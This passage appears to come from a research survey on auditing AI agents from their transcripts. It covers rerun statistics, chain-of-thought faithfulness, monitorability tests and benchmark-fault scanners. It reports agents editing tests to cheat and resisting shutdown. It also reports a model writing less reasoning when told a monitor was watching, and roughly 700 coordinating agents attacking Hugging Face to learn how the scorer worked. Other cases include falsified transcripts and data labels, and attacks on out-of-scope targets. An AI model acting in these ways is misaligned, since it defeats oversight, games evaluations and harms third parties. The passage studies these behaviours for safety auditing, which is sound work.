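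Agents behave differently from run to run, so one success after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which also restarts agents from saved states, treats a single pair of runs as a noisy measurement and relies on the average of many pairs.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs and an experimenter thinks that a repair would raise this to 50%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the repair does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power of the test). The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

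n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(z₁ + z₂)² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 0.48 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 94 runs in each condition and 188 in total.

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 360 runs per condition, and a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,570. Ten runs per condition would be enough to notice a drop as large as GPT-5's, from 92% to 1%.

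The formula assumes independent runs. If all 94 runs are attempts at the same task, the result holds for that task only. Repeated attempts at a few tasks provide less information about other tasks than 94 separate tasks would. Meng and colleagues used the same tasks in both conditions, which helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

ReplayRCA runs five continuations per failure in each condition. That is enough for an average over 62 failures, which uses 310 runs per condition, but it is weak evidence about any one failure. If the agent never succeeds after its original action, it must succeed in at least four of five continuations after the new one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

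### When the experiment produces the result

Changing one thing in an experiment may unintentionally change another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) made simple tasks longer until reasoning models failed, and concluded that these models only appear to think. Sinha and colleagues object that a longer task also gives models more chances to slip. The models followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, which suggests that a missing plan wasn't the cause. The dictionary experiment supports this objection, because it shows that models can fail at long tasks that require no reasoning. It doesn't prove that slips caused the failures in the earlier study, but a lack of reasoning is no longer needed to explain them.

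ImpossibleBench may have a similar problem. Its strict instructions told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, but the scaffold kept the agent going for a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% once it had a proper way to stop, so much of the original cheating depended on this conflict. In the shutdown experiment, 89% of the runs in which Gemini had advance notice of a shutdown and didn't comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may act differently when the shutdown is real.

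Restarting from a saved state can go wrong without anybody noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each one several times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copies agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault. Nobody has measured whether such a mismatch changes how a model behaves.

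Researchers can answer these objections by testing for artefacts experimentally. The shutdown study moved the shutdown to after the task, and ReplayRCA uses a placebo and checks that each restored run reproduces every recorded observation exactly. Anyone who suspects another artefact can add a condition that removes it. It also helps to read the probe's transcripts, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did when they discovered that some of the apparent disobedience was a misunderstanding.

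### When causes interact

Probes that change one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. For example, a hacking task might require both network access and a missing program. Adding either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Conversely, Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failure, in which case no single step is the root cause. In ReplayRCA, five of the 62 failures persisted after every single-action repair that the 13 models proposed.

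An experimenter can test the combinations. Two suspected causes give four conditions: neither change, the first, the second, and both. The experimenter can estimate the average effect of each change from the same runs, so testing the second cause requires few extra runs. But detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points as reliably as the 20-point rise above takes roughly 750 runs instead of 188. Ten suspected causes give 1,024 combinations, so reading transcripts becomes the practical way to decide which few are worth testing.

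Researchers can instead claim less. Meng and colleagues can say that their bundle of repairs raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode by 9.4 points without saying which package mattered or whether another model would gain as much. A benchmark's maintainers can act on that result. But a developer will need a further probe for each model to learn why GPT-5 responds to the option to stop while Claude Opus 4.1 mostly doesn't.

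## Does a transcript show why the agent acted as it did?

A developer who wonders why GPT-5 cheats less when it can ask for help might read its reasoning chains before running another experiment. Agents often write down what looks like a motive. For example, an auditor may find that an agent wrote that it would edit the tests because the task was impossible, and then edited them.

Critics doubt that the reasons a model writes are what caused its action. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, argue that models' explanations do not reliably reflect how an output was produced. The agent might have edited the tests no matter what it had written beforehand.

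The two camps partly want different things from the chain of thought, which can be good enough for monitoring and still explain the behaviour poorly. Someone who monitors agents for misbehaviour needs it to contain a warning sign, and can tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy in the rest. To explain the behaviour, it has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the action.

### Planting a hint

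The usual test of faithfulness introduces a known cause. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose the hint moves 40 of 100 answers to C, and the model mentions it in 12 of those cases, a rate of 30%. But models also change their answers at random. If five answers would have moved to C without the hint, only about 35 switches are due to the hint, and the rate is closer to 34%. When a hint has little effect, most of the switches are random and the rate is uninformative. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits results from such tests when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

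In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which became the critics' standard reference, Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models. The models disclosed the hint in only 1–20% of the cases where they used it, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. The same summary gives faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models that Young tested in 2026. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on how the hint reaches the model, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) states. An auditor therefore can't use a rate from one test to decide how far to trust a chain of thought from a different model and task.

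METR replied in 2025 that a model's written reasoning stays informative when the task requires reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint, but an agent planning a complicated cheat over many steps probably does need to write out its plan. If METR is right, the low rates at which models mention hints are a reason to doubt that a chain of thought will reveal small biases, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will reveal elaborate schemes.

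### Removing a thought

Hints can show whether a model leaves a cause out of its written reasoning. Researchers can also alter that reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on what was changed.

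Resampling applies the restart method to a single thought. Suppose an agent writes "the tests are broken" and then edits them. The experimenter goes back to just before that sentence and runs 100 continuations in which the model writes a different sentence, plus 100 that keep the original. If the agent edits the tests in 80 runs with the sentence and 78 without it, the sentence made little or no difference. If it edits them in 80 runs with the sentence and only 20 without it, the sentence mattered a lot. The experimenter also has to check that the model doesn't write the same thought later in the runs without the sentence, which would hide the effect.

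*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study that corrupted individual reasoning steps and found that steps stopped influencing the answer 70–85% of the way through the chain. The end of the chain may therefore read like a decision even though the answer was already fixed. Training may make this worse. In another study the paper cites, rewarding models only for correct answers lowered their faithfulness by 10–14 percentage points and left their accuracy unchanged.

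### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

All of these tests require running the model again. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) proposes a weaker check for people who have only stored transcripts. It tests whether the answer follows from the written reasoning. A consistent transcript may still be unfaithful, because a model can write a coherent justification for a choice it would have made anyway. But if the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, an auditor can't use the reasoning to explain the answer.

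Santano defined six kinds of inconsistency and built a scanner for them in Inspect Scout, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. To validate the scanner, Santano edited real transcripts to contain known faults, with only a handful of examples of each kind.

| Kind of inconsistency | What the transcript contains | Share the scanner caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent reasoning | Text that restates the question or never engages with it | 80% |
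| Contradictory reasoning | Arguments for incompatible directions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | Incoherent text that leads to no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | A conclusion in one direction and an answer in another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | Specific considerations that the answer ignores | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | Too little reasoning to have produced so specific an answer | 83% |

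Santano then scanned three models' answers on three safety evaluations. On open-ended moral questions, the scanner found inconsistencies in about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's development, the rates were 15% for DeepSeek, 26% for Gemini and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. The third evaluation had only one transcript per model, and the scanner flagged none of them. Santano suspects that requiring a single-letter answer encourages models to treat reasoning as a formality.

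The 26% for Gemini may reflect incomplete summaries instead of poor reasoning. Gemini's most common fault was perfunctory reasoning, but Google supplies only a summary of that reasoning. Santano acknowledges that the results depend on how complete these summaries are. The paper also reproduces a DeepSeek transcript that the scanner labelled inconsistent, although its reasoning field is empty. An empty field gives an auditor no evidence about the model's reasons, so it can't show that the model reasoned one way and answered another.

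### GPT-6 Astra writes less and controls it better

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), which has the newest measurements, reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the system card's main tests, Astra performs a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by its specificity. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none.

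The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths when given only the reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, but on a few tests the gap remained among longer chains. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification, which is the failure that hint tests are designed to detect. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which an auditor who reads only the reasoning would miss.

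Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, sometimes nothing, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught all of them.

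OpenAI in effect tested METR's argument by having Astra secretly solve maths problems during a coding task. It chose problems for which Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with the full record always noticed. Astra apparently can't hide reasoning that it has to write down, but it has to write down less than earlier models did. UK AISI put its time horizon on maths without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, and OpenAI reports that this kind of horizon may have grown about tenfold. METR's defence of reasoning chains therefore still holds for hard tasks, but fewer tasks are now hard enough to require written reasoning.

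OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased, but is quite confident that the model's architecture is not responsible. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. They fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI points out that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's alignment tests.

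### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to find out why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

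The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million each, each investigator would have had to read 72 million tokens a day to cover them all. They therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and checked selected passages themselves.

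They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also gives this as the most common reason. The count behind it covers 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged every motive that it detected in their transcripts:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
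| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A reset of the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels average 3.7 reasons per agent, and the top two are close. When the model had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully and found the two motives often hard to tell apart.

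The circumstances support the conclusion better than the tally does. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent with that belief had little use for another copy of the answer but a lot of use for information about the scorer. Before the attack, many of the agents had already spent days on other ways to fool the scorer. They also seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning, which gave them less reason to disguise it.

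This is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it leaves open what caused them to behave this way. METR suggests that impossible tasks, which make up an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym, led agents to look for ways to cheat. Rerunning the same agents on solvable tasks would test this, but OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that ran about 95% of them. Many agents also wrote that they wanted to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following a trained habit and describing it as a wish to help. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

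The investigators report several weaknesses in their analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It left a large amount of data out of one draft figure and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice the analyst lying but can't rule it out. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the six days available. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were all small and obvious tests.

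These problems weaken the negative findings most. The searches found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, and between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. The results would look the same if the analyst was charitable or careless, or if the agents had such thoughts but didn't write them down.

### When the auditor gets a summary, or nothing

The investigators could study stated motives directly because OpenAI gave them the raw reasoning. Outside auditors often receive less.

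If the developer supplies only a summary, an auditor can follow up on what it includes but can't conclude anything from what it omits. In a hint test, for example, if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may never have written about it, or the summary may have left it out. The auditor also can't use resampling without the model's own sentences to remove.

An auditor who can't see a model's reasoning can still compare its conduct with that of other models. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher effort settings, but it couldn't measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's reasoning. Apollo therefore can't tell whether Astra behaved better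 partly because it recognised the test more often. Deliberate underperformance presents a similar problem, because it can look the same as a lack of ability when an auditor sees only the actions.

Readers of METR's report see less of the evidence than METR did. OpenAI limited the report to thirty passages of raw reasoning, while the private version contained over 100. METR paraphrased others and marked the parts it was unsure how to interpret. OpenAI also chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that, in making some judgement calls, it tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check its interpretation of the unpublished reasoning.

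### Which claims need a probe

A complete and authentic transcript shows what an agent did, in what order, and what information it had received. It can also show that the agent recognised a rule before breaking it. One agent in the attack wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue, giving as its reasons that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An auditor can therefore rule out ignorance of the limit without assuming that the rest of the agent's written reasoning is faithful.

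The transcript shows that the agent gave two reasons for continuing, but it might have continued without either. To find out, an experimenter would have to give it a solvable task, or remove its peers' messages, and see whether it still attacked.

UK AISI has begun to do this kind of work with Astra, according to the OpenAI system card. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, so the wording made a large difference.

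Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, these tests are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But a model could also write that a target is fake and attack it even in a realistic setting. The transcripts fit both explanations, and UK AISI is running further experiments to find out which is true.

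## How accurately do human and model reviewers find faults and their causes?

Even when a transcript shows clearly what an agent did, the person or model reading it may get it wrong. Reviewers have to notice that a transcript contains a fault, such as a leaked answer, and identify the step or condition that made the run fail. Identifying the cause is much harder because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail without any error message, and an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

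### Scanning for four kinds of benchmark fault

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared scanners with human reviewers on four faults, which they adapted from Zhu and colleagues' checklist. All four are faults in the benchmark, but they can leave signs in an agent's run:

- Ground truth access: the agent can reach the answer without doing the task, for example in a results file or on the web.
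- Tool failure: a package, website or service that the task needs doesn't work.
- Guessing vulnerability: so few answers are plausible that an agent can pass by guessing.
- Answer format ambiguity: the task leaves out a requirement, such as the number of decimal places, and the grader then rejects correct work.

Five people scored transcripts from 0 (no evidence of the fault) to 3 (a clear fault that affects whether the agent passes). A score of 1 meant a potential fault, and Mohl and colleagues counted only scores of 2 and 3 as faults. They developed the scanners' prompts on 770 human-labelled transcripts and some tasks they had broken on purpose. Then they froze the prompts and ran them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test set had three benchmarks new to the scanners: KernelBench, CVE-Bench and τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench. It also had new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench,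 which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

Because faults were rare, a random sample would have contained too few to measure sensitivity. The team therefore aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted each result by the number of transcripts it represented. This took 742 reviews, counting each type of fault separately.

| Fault type | Faults confirmed, out of reviews | Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
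| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing vulnerability | 19 of 79 | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | 62 of 333 | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | 20 of 163 | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | 10 of 167 | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
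| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The team had hoped for about 100 confirmed faults of each type and found between 10 and 62. For tool failure, the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

The weighting also has a large effect on the estimates. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed format faults (70%), but its estimated sensitivity is only 25% because the six it missed came mostly from large pools of unflagged transcripts, so they represent many other faults in transcripts that nobody reviewed.

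High agreement with people didn't guarantee high sensitivity either. On the same fault, GPT-5.4's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.74 with the human scores, among the highest in the study. Weighted kappa covers the whole 0–3 scale and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so a scanner can score well by agreeing with people about which transcripts are merely doubtful.

### Knowing what the benchmark intends

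Tool failures were hard to judge because commands often fail in ordinary agent work, and a reviewer has to know which failures the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves Python packages uninstalled because setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged this as a tool failure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised it as intended. The two scanners agreed little on tool failures (weighted kappa 0.18), even though they had the same prompts and context.

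The ground truth scanner had similar trouble. The development set contained no conversations with customers, and on τ²-Bench, GPT-5.4 flagged ordinary conversation as a leak. It gave the highest severity score to an exchange about which order contained a tablet, while the human reviewer scored it 0. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to break into systems, the scanners flagged almost every run.

More context would probably help the scanners, as it did when CAISI gave its reviewer models the intended solutions. Mohl and colleagues didn't vary the context systematically and tuned the prompts only by hand, so they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do.

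The scanners did better when the evidence was in the text. In one SWE-bench Verified run, the agent searched the version history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 pointed to the message where the agent opened the fix. In a CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two line labels from the resulting plot, but the labels were already written in the plotting script. Mohl and colleagues believe nobody had reported this weakness of CORE-Bench before.

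### What a flag is worth

GPT-5.4's ground truth scanner has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, so most of its flags will be wrong when faults are rare. Suppose an evaluator runs it on 1,000 transcripts, of which 5% are faulty. The scanner flags 0.70 × 50 = 35 of the faulty transcripts and misses 15. It also flags 0.16 × 950 = 152 sound ones. Only 35 of the 187 flags, or 19%, are correct.

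With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of faulty transcripts, the share of flags that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

In the test set itself, 39% of this scanner's flags were correct, because the fault was more common there, at roughly one transcript in seven. The same arithmetic for 1,000 transcripts with 50 faults shows what the other options would give:

| Scanner for ground truth access | Faults caught | Sound transcripts flagged | Faults missed | Share of flags correct |
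| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 152 | 15 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 48 | 29 | 31% |
| Flag if either model flags | 38 | 190 | 12 | 16% |
| Average of the two scores, rounded down | 20 | 38 | 30 | 34% |

The best option depends on the purpose. Someone looking for one undeniable example of a leak would prefer few false flags. Misses matter when declaring a benchmark clean, and even the most sensitive combination misses a quarter of the faults.

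The raw share of flagged transcripts is also a poor estimate of how common a fault is. Here the scanner flags 18.7% of transcripts, although only 5% are faulty. If people check every flag and discard the wrong ones, the estimate becomes 3.5%, which is too low because the 15 missed faults are still missing. An evaluator who knows the scanner's error rates can correct for both kinds of error. If f is the share of transcripts flagged,

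π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

which gives 0.027 / 0.54 = 5%, as it should. But the correction depends heavily on the specificity, for which Mohl and colleagues give an interval of 0.82 to 0.86. At 0.82 the corrected estimate would be 1.3%, and at 0.86 it would be 8.4%. A scanner this accurate is useful for deciding which transcripts people should read first. It can't measure the frequency of a rare fault to within a few percentage points unless people also review some of the unflagged transcripts.

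### Reviewers who had seen the scanner's answer

The people who labelled the development set worked without the scanners. Those who labelled the test set could see the scanners' output.

This may have improved the labels. An explanation that cites message 69 of a long transcript can lead a reviewer to a leak they would otherwise have overlooked, and Mohl and colleagues report that some of the confirmed faults were difficult or impossible for their reviewers to identify without help. But the same explanation may persuade a reviewer to accept a doubtful flag, and a reviewer may look less carefully when the scanner has found no fault. Either effect moves the human labels towards the scanner's and makes the scanner look more accurate. If the reviewer and the scanner both overlook a fault, the transcript is counted as correctly left unflagged.

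The development set offers a rough check. For ground truth access, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.51 there and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.49, while both scored 0.50 on the test set. The similar scores are mildly reassuring, but the team had tuned the scanners on the development set, so scores should have fallen on new material. Reviewers' exposure to the scanners' answers could have hidden that fall. The two sets also had different mixes of benchmarks. Having some reviewers label the test transcripts without seeing the scanners' output would separate these explanations.

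### Naming the decisive error

Finding a tool failure in a transcript doesn't show that it affected the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the mistake that did. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the responsible agent and the step where the mistake occurred.

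They call a mistake by agent i at step t decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. The right answer is the earliest decisive mistake, which they count as the cause of the failure.

However, three experts produced the labels by reading, and nobody reran the systems to see whether the correction would have worked. Each expert labelled a third of the failures and was unsure about 15–30% of them. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. The labels are therefore the experts' untested predictions of what a rerun would show, which is what Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to. The experts also had to imagine the agent continuing competently after the correction, whereas in a real rerun it might have made another mistake a few steps later.

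Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of reading the logs, mostly with GPT-4o:

| Method | Average accuracy in naming the agent | Average accuracy in naming the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are simple averages over two kinds of system, each tested with and without giving the model the correct answer to the task. The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and approached zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

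The models did better when a rough answer was enough. On a hand-built system, a model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of cases. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in that system. A count of errors by agent may be all a developer needs to choose which component to improve, but this result covers only one system, and such a count doesn't help explain a particular failure.

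*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a different task, to find every error in a transcript. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, an average of 5.7 each, and the team reports high agreement on a separate set of 63 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research questions and 5% on coding tasks for joint accuracy, which requires both the right category and the right location. The coding transcripts were too long for three of the eight models to process.

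TRAIL's labels don't identify which error made a run fail. The annotators rated about 44% of the errors in generating output as low impact, so a model could find many real errors and still not explain the failure. TRAIL's error frequencies don't describe ordinary agents, because the team added constraints to the coding agent's prompt to provoke mistakes.

### Reading more of the record

Newer models have not solved these benchmarks. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, report joint accuracies of 14.3% for GPT-5.5 and 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a single pass over TRAIL. They argue that a model tends to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of a long record unread.

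To test this, they had the judge (the model making the diagnosis) continue for three more turns. In one condition, they asked it only to reconsider its answer. In the other, called Continual Search, they told it to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't examined. They used four existing benchmarks and a new one, MegaRCA-Mix, which contains the complete records of 50 failed runs, including configuration files and the grader's output. People labelled the first consequential error in each run.

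| Benchmark | Median length in tokens | GPT-5.5: one pass / reconsider / search | Claude Opus 4.8: one pass / reconsider / search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.356 / 0.569 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.479 / 0.608 |
| TRAIL, joint accuracy | 100,000 | 0.143 / 0.170 / 0.207 | 0.133 / 0.135 / 0.152 |
| TELBench, research tasks | 39,000 | 0.182 / 0.212 / 0.242 | 0.091 / 0.091 / 0.152 |
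| AgentRx, customer service | 7,200 | 0.310 / 0.345 / 0.241 | 0.414 / 0.379 / 0.379 |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 2,400 | 0.516 / 0.492 / 0.437 | 0.373 / 0.349 / 0.349 |

(Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.)

The extra search helped on the three benchmarks with long records and hurt on the two with short ones. Raj and colleagues explain that when a judge has already read everything, the prompt only pressures it to change its answer. The pattern fits their explanation, but some of the differences are tiny. On TELBench, each model gained only two correct answers across 33 runs. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 improved just as much when it was only asked to reconsider, so new evidence can't be the whole explanation. The TRAIL result for Claude Opus 4.8 is firmer, since searching beat reconsidering in all four repetitions.

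When Raj and colleagues took a majority vote across four independent readings of TRAIL by Claude Opus 4.8, the model's score on another measure, which weights the error categories, fell from 0.482 to 0.430. Continual Search raised it to 0.543.

A judge that reads only the agent's transcript can misdiagnose a failure. In one case, an agent had scheduled an event and emailed an invitation to the user's friend, and it was supposed to reschedule or cancel if the friend couldn't come. From the transcript alone, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the agent had given up after about three seconds and was at fault. It then opened a configuration file and a console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had never delivered a reply. The judge changed its diagnosis to a fault in the environment, which matched the human label.

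In a single pass over MegaRCA-Mix, Claude Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the failures that people had attributed to the benchmark. After one more turn of searching, it identified 50%, without wrongly blaming the benchmark in any other run. Raj and colleagues gave the same records to Auto Benchmark Audit, Wang and colleagues' tool for finding benchmark faults. It caught 83% of these failures, but only 51% of its flags were correct. A developer who relies on a single pass may therefore retrain an agent when the fault is in the benchmark.

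### Right answers from too little evidence

A diagnosis can also be right by luck. Who&When and MegaRCA-Mix give a model full credit for naming the correct cause, even if it never read the passage that proves it.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measures how accurately agents find the causes of faults that the researchers created themselves. They break one part of a working data pipeline and keep the case if the break reliably produces a symptom. An agent then sees the symptom and has to name the broken part. Because the researchers know which part they broke, no expert has to judge the cause. The agents diagnose databases rather than other agents' transcripts, so their accuracy may not carry over to transcripts, but the method for checking evidence could.

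In their running example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million. Someone has shifted the dates in a table of exchange rates, so payments are converted at the previous day's rate. The evidence path has three parts: the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. The share of the path that the agent inspected is its evidence recall:

evidence recall = (parts of the path inspected) / (parts in the path)

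Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported if the agent's recall is below one half. An agent that opens only one of the three parts and then names the exchange rates has a recall of 1/3, so its answer is correct but unsupported.

Seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. On average, they named the correct cause 48% of the time, ranging from 19.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. This share ranged only from 15% to 23%, so the more accurate models still made lucky guesses.

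All 75 lucky guesses were among the 326 correct diagnoses of cases with an explicit failure, such as a build error. The other 105 correct diagnoses, in cases where a value was wrong but nothing had raised an error, were all supported. An error message that names the missing column lets the agent guess the cause without tracing anything. When the team made the symptom vague and withheld the logs, both accuracy and lucky guessing fell.

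A model reading an agent's transcript can take the same shortcut by blaming the last error message, which is sometimes the right answer. Checking which passages the model opened would expose some of these guesses. But opening a passage doesn't prove that it influenced the diagnosis, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure can also be unfair to an agent that reaches the answer by another valid route. They found that in 7 of 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

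### When expert readers differ

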